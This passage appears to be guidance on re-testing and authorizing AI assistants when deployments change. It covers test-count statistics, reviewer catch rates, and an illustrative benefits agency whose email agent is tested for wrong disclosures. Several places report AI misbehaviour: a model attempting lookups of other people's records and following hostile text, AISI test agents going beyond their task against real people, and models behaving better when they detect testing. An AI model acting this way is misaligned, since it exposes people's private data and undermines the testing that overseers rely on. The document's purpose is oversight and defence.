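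Claims that a model cannot do something may expire sooner than other claims. Developers work hard to make models better at planning and understanding their situation, and those abilities would also help a model scheme. A finding that software blocks outgoing email should last longer, although a more capable model might find another way to send information out.

The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. DeepMind may have meant the safety case as research, and may have relevant unpublished documents. Even so, an official who inherits a safety case should ask which of these two claims the evidence was meant to support.

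### What each change affects

The table gives a starting point for systems built on a language model. If several conditions change, the agency needs to run the tests in every matching row and can keep only the evidence that remains valid after all the changes.

| Change | Evidence usually worth keeping | Tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of familiar cases | Results by case type; security of the hosting | More cases of the types that became more common |
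| New type of case, language or law | Results for the old cases that the change does not affect | New cases with correct answers, checked by people who know the subject and language |
| New model version | Hosting, sign-in and enforced permissions | Accuracy, refusals, tool use and resistance to hostile text, on the same cases as before where possible |
| New system prompt | Hosting, sign-in and enforced permissions | Refusals, accuracy and tool calls with the exact new wording |
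| New scaffold | Limits that software still enforces on every call | Whole tasks from start to finish; what each step receives |
| Access to private data | Encryption and sign-in | Limits on which records the system can open; attempts to make it disclose them |
| Access to content from outsiders | Encryption and sign-in; accuracy on ordinary cases | Prompt injection against the complete system |
| A tool that sends or changes something | Quality of written answers, if the task and prompt stay the same | Permitted and forbidden calls; approvals; combinations with existing access |
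| Less human review, or different reviewers | Error rates before review | How many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch |
| New hosting or supplier | Model behaviour, if the model, prompt and filters are identical | Security of the new hosting; proof that the filters are the same |

The table lists tests to run and does not predict their results. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows why old results may not carry over. In its game, three AI agents had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target, and if they fell short, a rule determined which of them were eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, five rules and 228 combinations of resources and targets. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

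The safest rule also depended on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9 percent of agents lost, but the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58 percent lost. Chen concludes that teams can reuse the procedure in a new deployment but not the benchmark's numbers, and should recertify their rules after any change of model, prompt, orchestration or rule.

The game is very simple and several of the models are small, so Chen's percentages cannot predict how agents would behave in an office. But eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 set-ups. A bad result that recurs across many models may therefore be worth carrying over to a new context as a warning, even when a good result needs a new test.

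### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails on a fraction q of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent, which is approximately:

**upper bound = 3 ÷ n**

If no test fails, 300 tests support a claim at 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the second claim would need about 4,600 tests.

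A good system can still fail this kind of test. The table shows how often systems with different true failure rates would get through 300 cases without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A system that fails on 0.5 percent of cases meets the 1 percent target, yet it would fail the test almost four times in five. An agency can allow for this by planning a larger test that tolerates one failure, which takes about 475 cases to support the same 1 percent claim. The agency has to choose the rule in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable will sometimes approve a system that misses the target.

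Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the assumptions behind this calculation in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The tests must be independent and have the same mix of cases as real operation, and testers must be able to recognize every failure. There must also be more than 100 tests and no failures. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that its protection system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

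Tests of a nuclear protection system are easier to grade than an assistant's letters, because testers know that the system should shut down the reactor in each simulated emergency. If graders miss one in five serious errors in the letters, 300 apparently clean tests support an upper bound on the serious error rate of about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. The agency can estimate the share of errors its graders miss by planting known errors in the letters.

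The cases also have to cover the system's actual work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests of AI systems must be complete and statistically representative. Three hundred letters drawn at random from last year's files may be representative but contain no rare, dangerous cases. The office should test such cases separately and leave them out of the overall rate, or weight them by how often they occur.

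The calculation also does not apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker chooses the case most likely to work and can change it after each failure, so 300 failed prompt injections do not show that 99 percent of future ones will fail.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Many claims cannot be held to a standard of zero failures. If editors accepted 90 percent of the old assistant's drafts without changes, the office may want to know whether a new version does about as well. It can check this with an equivalence test, for which it first sets the largest difference in acceptance rate that would not matter.

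For two separate sets of cases, the number needed in each set is approximately:

**n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here p is the success rate and d is the margin, the largest acceptable difference. The constant 8.56 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the versions equivalent to 5 percent and gives an 80 percent chance of confirming equivalence if they are equally good (the test's power). At a 90 percent success rate and a 2-point margin, n is about 3,850 per version, so editors would have to grade 7,700 drafts. A 5-point margin would need about 620 per version.

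With 500 cases per version, the office would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of just under 6 points. Suppose editors accept 450 of 500 drafts from the old version and 430 of 500 from the new one. The difference is not significant at the 5 percent level under the usual test, but the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 8 points. A "not significant" result therefore does not show that the new version is as good as the old one.

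Running both versions on the same cases can save a lot of work, because difficult cases then affect both scores. If the versions get different results on 6 percent of cases, about 1,280 cases are enough for the 2-point margin. The office needs access to the old version, or at least its saved answers to the same cases. An agency that inherits only a summary score can't make this comparison.

The margin should depend on the harm an error would cause. A 2-point drop in drafts that need no editing means some extra work for editors, but a 2-point rise in letters with the wrong appeal deadline would misinform 200 more people in every 10,000. No agency should accept the second margin merely because it can't afford a larger test.

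### Why repeated prompts count for less

A team that runs 30 prompts ten times each gets 300 results, but the results are not independent, because a model that handles a prompt correctly once will probably do so again. If each prompt always gave the same result, the team would have learned about only 30 cases, and 30 cases without a failure support an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate.

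When repeats are similar but not identical, statisticians estimate the effective number of tests:

**effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)**

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per prompt, and r measures how closely repeats agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 5.5 percent. When no run fails, r can't be estimated from the results, so the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of runs.

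Running the same letter several times shows how much a model's answers vary, which is particularly useful if a rare bad answer could do serious harm. But an office with a budget for 300 runs learns more about its overall error rate by testing 300 different letters than by repeating fewer letters.

Prompts can also be related without being identical. Thirty versions of one letter with different names and dates may all contain the same difficulty. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for AI agents in the workplace, accounts for this by calculating its margins of error from its 76 source tasks instead of treating every case as separate. An official who inherits a test report should ask how many source tasks the test used.

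Results from tests run close together in time can also be correlated. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that persistent operating conditions can produce long runs of success. A month without failures at a benefits office may reflect a month with no rule changes and few appeals.

Test results from agents are also harder to count, because memory and tool use make later results depend on earlier ones. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits its method to tasks that each start in a new session. If an agent saves a wrong address and later uses it in forty letters, the forty errors have one cause, so they are closer to one failure than to forty. The same is true of forty correct letters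 based on one correct record. Testers can reset the system between tasks, but they also need some long runs without resets if staff will use it that way.

Doubt about whether tests are independent can limit what any number of them proves. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that doubt in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, under some starting assumptions, further tests without failures add no confidence. A team in that position should look for different kinds of test cases before running more of the same kind.

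### Counting old results in part

Old tests can still count when the mix of cases changes. Reweighting works well if they found some errors, but if they found none it gives an error rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Bishop and Povyakalo provide an upper bound for this situation:

**upper bound = 3 × the largest value of (pᵢ ÷ nᵢ)**

For each type of case, pᵢ is its share of the new work and nᵢ is the number of clean tests it received. The type with the fewest clean tests relative to that share determines the bound.

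Suppose the first agency tested 3,000 English drafts and none named the wrong person. Only 5 percent of its cases were unusual, so 150 of the tests covered unusual cases. At the regional office, 40 percent of the English cases are unusual. The upper bound on the error rate there is 3 × 0.4 ÷ 150, or 0.8 percent, compared with 0.1 percent at the first agency. Because unusual cases are eight times as common at the office, the 3,000 old tests give the same bound as 375 error-free tests on the office's own mix of English cases.

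If the office can accept a bound of 1 percent, it needs no new tests of this claim. To keep the original bound of 0.1 percent, it needs 1,200 tests of unusual cases, 1,050 of them new. Starting again would take 3,000 tests.

The bound can rise sharply when a rare type of case becomes common. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, one type received only 6 of 3,000 tests, and its share of the work then rose from 0.2 to 10.2 percent. This raised the bound from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, or 4 percent by a more exact calculation. Another 300 tests of that type would have kept the bound to about 0.2 percent. An agency that expects others to reuse its results could therefore help them a great deal by testing rare cases more often than its own work requires.

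Like reweighting, this method assumes that each type of case is as difficult as before. It can't make old results valid after the model or system prompt changes. The simple formula also needs at least three clean tests of the type of case that sets the bound.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a move to conditions that are probably no harder, using the example of a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. They assume that an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is at least as safe, and 80 percent confident beforehand that the failure rate in each season is no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs.

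In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter. The ratio holds only under these assumptions. An agency that moves from difficult cases to easier ones could make a similar argument, but the regional office could not, because its cases are harder.

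A record of safe operation is stronger evidence of future safety when neither the system nor the way people use it changes. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calculates how far such a record can support gradually wider use. If engineers are 90 percent sure beforehand that a system has no dangerous faults, a period of operation without mishaps justifies about 94 percent confidence in a mishap-free period five times as long. The result assumes no changes to the system or its use, and a single mishap invalidates the argument.

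Few people could be 90 percent sure that a language model has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider their method most suitable for simple safety monitors in controlled settings. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent is a short program that blocks email to outside addresses. Two agencies that run the same program with the same rules could reasonably give some weight to each other's clean records, even if they use different models.

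### Targeted or full re-testing

Targeted re-testing lets an agency focus its effort where the old evidence is weakest. The regional office can check 1,050 unusual cases instead of 3,000 mixed ones, and use the time saved to test Spanish letters and the new editing arrangement. Rerunning the whole original test suite can also create false confidence, because if the suite contains no Spanish letters, the results won't show how the system handles them.

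The argument for full re-testing is that failures often come from combinations of separately approved functions, such as access to files, incoming email and automatic replies. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe how a model could chain file reads, interface calls and configuration changes that each look harmless. In an example from Cuneo and colleagues that involves no attacker, a bank lets its assistant make investments as well as pay bills. Each function could pass its own tests, but an investment could still spend the money set aside for an approved bill.

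Small risks also add up across claims. If an agency tests for ten kinds of serious error separately and shows that each occurs in fewer than 1 percent of letters, up to 10 percent of letters could still contain one. If it instead tested 300 complete letters for all ten errors and found none, it would show that fewer than 1 percent of letters contain any of them.

A claim-by-claim comparison also depends on somebody noticing what changed. The program staff who fill in the table may be under pressure to launch, which gives them a reason to mark a condition as unchanged without checking it. A reviewer from outside the project can reduce this risk by looking for conditions missing from the list. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months. That is too much work for a letter-writing tool but may be reasonable for a system that handles thousands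 of medical files.

For most changes, it is probably best to re-test each affected claim and then test the complete system on realistic tasks. The second test should use the real connections, permissions and reviewers, because a simulated component can hide a fault, as it did with Ariane 5. Starting again makes more sense if the model, data and tools have all changed, or if the old package leaves most conditions unstated. In either case, few findings about behaviour would carry over, and sorting through them could take longer than writing new tests.

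A test of 300 varied tasks has a 95 percent chance of revealing a harmful interaction that occurs in 1 percent of tasks, but only about a one in four chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.1 percent. Testers should therefore add tasks that target the combinations they suspect, such as a hostile email that arrives while the assistant has a sensitive file open, and report those results separately from the overall failure rate.

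## A worked example: from drafting assistant to case-handling agent

Agency A has authorized an AI assistant that drafts summaries of public documents, such as regulations and audit reports, for its staff. Agency B, which pays disability benefits, wants to use the same certified service and the same model version to read claimants' files, look up payment records and send email. Both agencies are invented, and their figures are illustrative. The setting is realistic, since *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) describes a demonstration project in the same field.

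The hosting and the model stay the same, but B changes the system prompt, data, tools and users. B's assistant would have access to private data, read content from outsiders and be able to send information out, which together make data theft possible.

### Sorting the claims

B's staff first list the claims that must be true for the new system to be acceptable, then look in A's package for evidence on each one.

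| Claim | Evidence in A's package | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor encrypts stored data | Assessor's report | Reused | Same hosting and settings |
| The vendor finds and fixes weaknesses in its servers | Assessor's report and monthly scans | Reused | Same servers, and the scans are current |
| Logs show what the assistant did | Logs of questions and answers | Re-tested | A had no record lookups or emails to log |
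| Summaries are accurate | 1% of summaries had a significant error | Re-tested | Case files include scanned letters and contradictory forms |
| The assistant refuses improper requests | Refusals in chat | Re-tested | B adds tools and a new system prompt |
| Hostile text in a document does no serious harm | The worst result was a distorted summary | Re-tested | At B, the same text could trigger a lookup or an email |
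| The assistant opens only the case a caseworker is working on | None | New | A connected no records |
| Emails give nobody information they have no right to see | None | New | A sent no email |

A's package saves B most of the work of assessing the vendor's servers. But it contains no evidence about whether the assistant opens the right records or emails the right information, the two things that matter most to claimants.

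### How many emails to test

The claim about emails is the hardest to support. B counts an email as a wrong disclosure if it goes to the wrong person or gives the right person private details about someone else. B expects to send 20,000 emails a month, and its authorizing official decides that the agency can tolerate an average of one wrong disclosure a month. That makes the allowed rate 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percent.

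If nothing else stops a bad email, B needs about 60,000 clean tests (3 ÷ 0.00005) to support that rate at 95 percent confidence. The agency would take three months to send that many emails. Checking them against the files at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours. It would be much faster to put marked details in invented files and have a program search the emails for them, but B would still need 60,000 different cases.

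Now suppose a caseworker reads every email before it goes out. The number of wrong disclosures that get through each month is:

**W = N × m × (1 − c)**

N is the number of emails, m is the share of the model's drafts that contain a wrong disclosure, and c is the share of those that caseworkers catch. If caseworkers catch 95 percent, W is at most one as long as m is at most 0.1 percent, because 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1. B then needs only about 3,000 clean tests, or 250 hours of checking.

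Human approval has cut the testing by a factor of 20, so the calculation depends heavily on the 95 percent figure. It also assumes that the test emails resemble real ones, that graders notice every wrong disclosure, and that caseworkers see the whole email, including its attachments and the recipient's address.

### Evidence on human approval

Recent studies give little reason to assume that people catch 95 percent of an AI system's errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions in total, blocking only 60 percent.

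The figure is probably too low for B. Participants had no special training and spent about 11 minutes on the study. Some may have welcomed an unrequested action, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked 68 percent. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, which is closer to the mistake B fears.

Asking people less often did not help in this study. Another group set standing rules in advance and saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. The rule-setters had mostly chosen "ask", then approved the assistant's requests.

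The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of errors in the digits, about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of errors that they had to understand the task's rules to recognize. An email with another claimant's payment history resembles a figure from the wrong category. An email that tells a landlord about a tenant's diagnosis is more like an error that requires understanding the rules, because every fact in it may be correct.

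The table applies these catch rates to B's emails. The middle column assumes that 0.1 percent of the model's drafts contain a wrong disclosure.

| Catch rate | Basis | Wrong disclosures a month | Clean tests needed to allow one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | B's assumption | 1 | 3,000 |
| 82% | Digit errors (Beck and colleagues) | 3.6 | 10,800 |
| 77% | Figures from the wrong place (Beck and colleagues) | 4.6 | 13,800 |
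| 60% | Unrequested actions (Yan) | 8 | 24,000 |
| 31% | Rule errors (Beck and colleagues) | 13.8 | 41,400 |
| 0% | No approval | 20 | 60,000 |

None of these people were caseworkers. Experience may help, but expertise alone doesn't guarantee a high rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted, including 55 percent of the largest and 29 percent of the smallest, and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. B's caseworkers should do better, because addresses are less a matter of opinion than ratings are. Planners elsewhere have also assumed less than 95 percent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors an AI system flags, and also tries 60 and 100 percent. Its reviewers know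 that each case may contain an error, whereas B's would be reading emails that are nearly all fine.

Privacy errors may be especially easy to miss. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message and then compare it with one from an AI agent that disclosed sensitive information. Nearly half preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7 percent in people's own drafts to between 38.4 and 55.0 percent, depending on how the "both good" answers are counted. The models are old, but the study is still useful evidence about reviewers. Nobody had told the participants to look for privacy problems, and many judged the messages on tone and wording instead.

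Reviewers are also poor judges of their own performance. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people working with a coding agent, found that participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail but often missed defects that produced no warning, and remained highly confident. A wrong disclosure produces no warning either, because the email looks finished and arrives normally. B therefore can't rely on asking caseworkers whether they check carefully.

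### Tired reviewers

Suppose B has 40 caseworkers, so each approves about 500 emails a month. If 0.1 percent of drafts contain a wrong disclosure, each caseworker will see one every two months on average. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an AI system's work less once it had done well for a while. If B's catch rate fell from 95 to 80 percent, the number of wrong disclosures sent would rise from one a month to four, with no change to the model.

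Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files. In 80 of them, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts did not make clear what the action would do. B can remove any "approve all" button, but it can't stop a caseworker from clicking "approve" 25 times in a row.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and planting wrong proposals that software blocks before they take effect. A caseworker who approves a three-page reply in four seconds has not read it. Reading time alone can't show that someone noticed an error, so B also needs the planted proposals.

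### Measuring B's own catch rate

B would need to plant about 60 wrong disclosures, and caseworkers would need to catch all of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 95 percent. But B is combining this finding with one about the model, and either could be wrong, so B can require 97.5 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent confident in both. That raises the numbers to about 3,700 clean emails and 74 planted wrong disclosures, with every planted disclosure caught.

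Caseworkers with a true catch rate of 98 percent would have only a 22 percent chance of catching all 74 planted errors. B therefore decides in advance to plant 300 errors and accept up to seven misses, a test that the same caseworkers would pass about three times in four.

The planted errors have to resemble the model's own. Suppose caseworkers catch 99 percent of emails addressed to a stranger but only 60 percent of emails that give a claimant a relative's details. If nine in ten planted errors are of the first kind, B will measure a catch rate of 95 percent. If the model's own errors are split evenly between the two kinds, the real rate is just under 80 percent, and B needs 12,300 clean tests instead of 3,000.

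*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that when doctors use a language model as a second reader, safety improves only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Two claimants with the same name and birth year could confuse both the assistant and the caseworker. Multiplying the model's error rate by the caseworker's average miss rate would then underestimate how often errors get past review.

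Caseworkers should also believe that the planted errors came from the assistant. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they thought AI had given it. If B's caseworkers behave the same way, a test using errors that appear to come from a colleague would overstate how often they catch the assistant's errors.

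In B's first trial, caseworkers catch 83 of 100 planted errors. That isn't good enough, so B changes the way they work:

- Software blocks any email to an address that is not recorded for the case.
- The approval screen lists each personal detail in the email, with a link to the page it came from, and asks whether this recipient may see it.
- A caseworker can return a draft with one click, without writing a correction. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right answer, although they also raised fewer false alarms.
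- Nobody approves more than 30 emails a day.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers some support for the links to sources. In that study, people checked court files for the documents that debt cases require. With an assistant that cited its sources, they worked faster and made 48 percent fewer errors about the debtor's address. But a better screen does not always improve accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that helped people find an agent's errors faster but made no meaningful difference to how often they judged its answers correctly. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. Only 12 people took part, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, but B has good reason to measure how well its new screen works before relying on it.

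In the second trial, caseworkers catch 294 of 300 planted errors, and B accepts the 95 percent.

### The test results

B sets every pass mark before testing. The results are illustrative.

| Claim | Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs show what the assistant did | 200 lookups and emails by testers | All 200 reached B's security staff | Pass |
| Summaries are accurate | 600 case files; true error rate must be below 5% | 18 significant errors (3%) | Pass |
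| The assistant opens only the current case, even on improper requests | 300 requests for other people's records | The model attempted 12 lookups; software blocked all 12 | Pass |
| Hostile text does no serious harm | 60 scenarios, 20 attempts in each | The model followed the text in 7 scenarios; no private data got out | Pass |
| Ordinary emails disclose nothing wrongly | 3,700 emails | No wrong disclosures | Pass |
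| Caseworkers catch wrong disclosures | 300 planted errors | 294 caught | Pass |
| Persuasive requests from third parties fail | 40 requests; no bad draft may get past a caseworker | 9 drafts disclosed too much; caseworkers approved 4 | **Fail** |

The error rate for summaries is three times A's, so B would have misled its official by copying A's figure. It still passes because caseworkers have the file open and can check anything important.

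Two of the passes depend on software outside the model. The model tried to open other people's records and sometimes obeyed hostile text, but the software limited it to the open case and to recorded addresses. If an administrator loosened either limit, B would have to treat both results as failures.

In the failed test, testers posed as people already recorded on a case, such as a landlord, an employer or a former partner, and asked for "all relevant details", giving a plausible reason. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) describes such requests, which look like legitimate email tasks but press the agent for private details. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers got an agent with mailbox access to show someone other than its owner unredacted emails, which included a Social Security number and a bank account number.

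Caseworkers approved four of the nine bad drafts, even though they had caught 98 percent of the planted errors. The same features that made the requests seem reasonable to the caseworkers had led the model to write the bad drafts. Nine drafts are too few to calculate a new catch rate, but they show that the 98 percent rate does not apply to this kind of email.

### What the official authorizes

DoD's guide requires a limited "Authorization to Operate with Conditions" when the evidence for a system is inadequate, along with a plan that records the deficiencies and how to fix them. B is a civilian agency, but its official can also limit an authorization to certain functions.

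| Function | Decision | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the open case for a caseworker | Authorized | Caseworkers check important facts in the file |
| Look up payment records | Authorized | Current case only, with no power to change a record |
| Email the claimant | Authorized | Recorded address only; a caseworker approves every email, up to 30 a day |
| Email landlords, employers, relatives and other contacts | Withheld | Failed the test of persuasive requests |
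| Send any email without approval | Withheld | B has 3,700 clean tests and would need 60,000 |
| Work on cases that contain a confidential address | Withheld | A normal reply to the right person could reveal it |

If a tenth of the 20,000 emails go to third parties, caseworkers will have to write about 2,000 a month themselves. B's managers may propose having a second caseworker approve these emails instead. That could work, but the second caseworker may find a false story as convincing as the first did, so B would have to repeat the test with both approvers before lifting the restriction.

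The authorization names the model version, the system prompt and the approval screen that B tested. It also caps the volume at 20,000 emails a month, because at 40,000 the same error rates would allow two wrong disclosures. It does not let the assistant recommend who should receive a benefit, since that would probably be a high-impact use.

The official is still accepting that one person's private information may be wrongly disclosed each month. No calculation can show whether that is acceptable. If the official would accept only one disclosure a year, B would need about 36,000 clean tests even if human approval caught 95 percent of errors, and 720,000 without human approval.

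### If B drops email or only changes department

Suppose B gives up email and has the assistant show its summaries and draft replies only to the caseworker. An attacker then has no direct way to get data out, provided the display doesn't load external images or links. B no longer needs 3,700 test emails or a measured approval rate to authorize the assistant. B still has to test the summaries, the limits on records, the logs and the effect of hostile text, since a planted sentence could mislead a caseworker about a claim.

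Much of the saving disappears if caseworkers paste the drafts into their own email. The same wrong details could then reach the same people, and B would have neither the approval screen nor the block on unrecorded addresses. Before choosing this option, B should watch a few caseworkers use the assistant for a week. If most of them copy its drafts into email, B still needs the email tests.

If the only change is the department, B needs very little new evidence. Suppose a policy office at B wants the assistant to summarize public documents, exactly as A's staff do, with A's system prompt and no tools. B can reuse A's findings on encryption, server security, refusals and hostile text. B still has to connect its own accounts and logs, and its official has to sign the authorization.

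The accuracy of the summaries depends on what the office reads. If its documents are regulations and audit reports like A's, B can rely on A's error rate after checking a few dozen summaries for unexpected errors. If the office mostly reads actuarial reports full of tables, B should test the system's summaries of a few hundred of them. B should also ask how the office will use the summaries. A's staff read them alongside the original documents, but an office that publishes them on its website would need someone to check each one first.

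## Keeping the decision valid after approval

Agency B's official approved the assistant as the agency had tested it. Afterwards, the vendor will update the model, claimants will send new kinds of letters, and caseworkers will get used to the approval screen. B therefore needs a way to notice when its evidence no longer describes the system in use.

### Conditions with dates

An authorization with conditions lets a system run before its owner has fixed every known weakness. The plan of action and milestones should give each weakness a date, a test that would show it is fixed, and a consequence if the date passes. B's plan might include these entries:

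| Weakness | Limit for now | Date and test | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers approve persuasive requests from third parties | No emails to third parties | March 31: 40 new requests, with two approvers | The limit stays |
| Security staff check tool calls by hand once a week | 10,000 emails a month | February 28: automatic alerts catch 50 staged violations | Email stops |
| Scanned letters may contain confidential addresses | No cases with such an address | June 30: software finds the addresses in 300 scans | The limit stays |

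Missing the first or third date does not harm claimants, because B has not switched those functions on. But B is already sending email with a known weakness, so if managers keep postponing the second date, the official will have accepted that weakness permanently without deciding to.

### Continuous authorization

Under a continuous authorization, ongoing monitoring replaces renewal on a fixed date. The official sees current evidence and can act on it at any time. DoD requires three competencies for this, including active cyber defence and continuous monitoring. It has published criteria for teams that release software continuously, but in its July 2025 guide it deferred the criteria for AI systems.

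This approach suits AI systems because they change more often than every three years. But monitoring covers only what somebody chose to measure. A dashboard that tracks missing patches and failed sign-ins would show nothing wrong if the assistant gave people the wrong appeal deadline. DoD's guide lets system owners and the department's AI office decide how often to check performance.

DoD requires a review of a deployed system's security controls at least once a year. B could use a similar yearly review to recheck the conditions behind each claim, including conditions that produce no alerts. An organization that inherits a DoD package should also check whether the system was exempted from monitoring, because officials can accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system as long as they justify it in writing.

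### What to log and when to act

For each task, B should log the model and prompt versions, the records the assistant opened, every tool call (including blocked ones), the draft, the approver's decision and the email sent. With only the final email, investigators could not tell whether the model, the software or the caseworker had failed. The log will contain medical details, so it needs the same protection as the case files.

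B should decide in advance what each result will lead to:

| What B finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The assistant opens a record outside the current case | Pause lookups, because the software limit has failed |
| An email reaches an unrecorded address | Pause all email |
| Caseworkers miss 4 or more of 50 planted errors in a month | Halve the daily limit on approvals and repeat the full approval test |
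| Caseworkers reject 30 or more drafts in a month for wrong disclosures | Re-test the email claim |
| A new form appears in more than 5 percent of cases | Test that form; keep the assistant off it until then |

The figure of 30 comes from B's own assumptions. Caseworkers will reject about 19 drafts a month if 0.1 percent of the 20,000 monthly drafts contain a wrong disclosure and caseworkers catch 95 percent of those. By chance alone, rejections would reach 30 in only about 1 percent of months. If the model's error rate doubled, they would reach 30 in roughly nine months out of ten.

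Wrong disclosures that get past caseworkers are a much slower signal of change. B expects one a month, and some recipients will never report theirs. Even if every recipient reported them, B would see three or more in about 8 percent of months with no change in the system. B should investigate each one but can't rely on the monthly count to detect a change.

A fall in rejections is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or caseworkers may have stopped reading. The planted errors help B tell which happened. Caseworkers would miss about one of the 50 if they catch 98 percent, and about ten if they catch 80 percent.

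B also has to check that its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on chats with its contractors until April 2026. A document stating that the filters existed would have been accurate during that whole period. Every day, B could send a harmless test message that its filter should block, and raise an alert if the message gets through.

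Attackers can also exploit the monitoring itself. DoD warns that hostile queries can raise its cost. If B's staff read every suspicious email, an attacker could send 5,000 of them to make staff miss the one that matters, so B needs to limit the number of messages it accepts from each sender.

Stopping a system can do harm too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. If B switched off email without warning, claimants could miss deadlines while caseworkers wrote thousands of replies by hand. B should rehearse a partial shutdown in which the assistant still summarizes files. It should also decide which replies caseworkers will write first.

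In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It responded with a partial pause, stopping its highest-risk cyber tests, and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By October it had made the changes and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Naming the changes at the start let staff judge when the pause could end.

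### Why behaviour in operation can differ from behaviour under test

Two deployments can match on every condition an agency has listed and still behave differently. Testers start with a clean session, while a caseworker may keep one open all afternoon. Users learn which requests the assistant handles badly and rephrase them. The model may also detect that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

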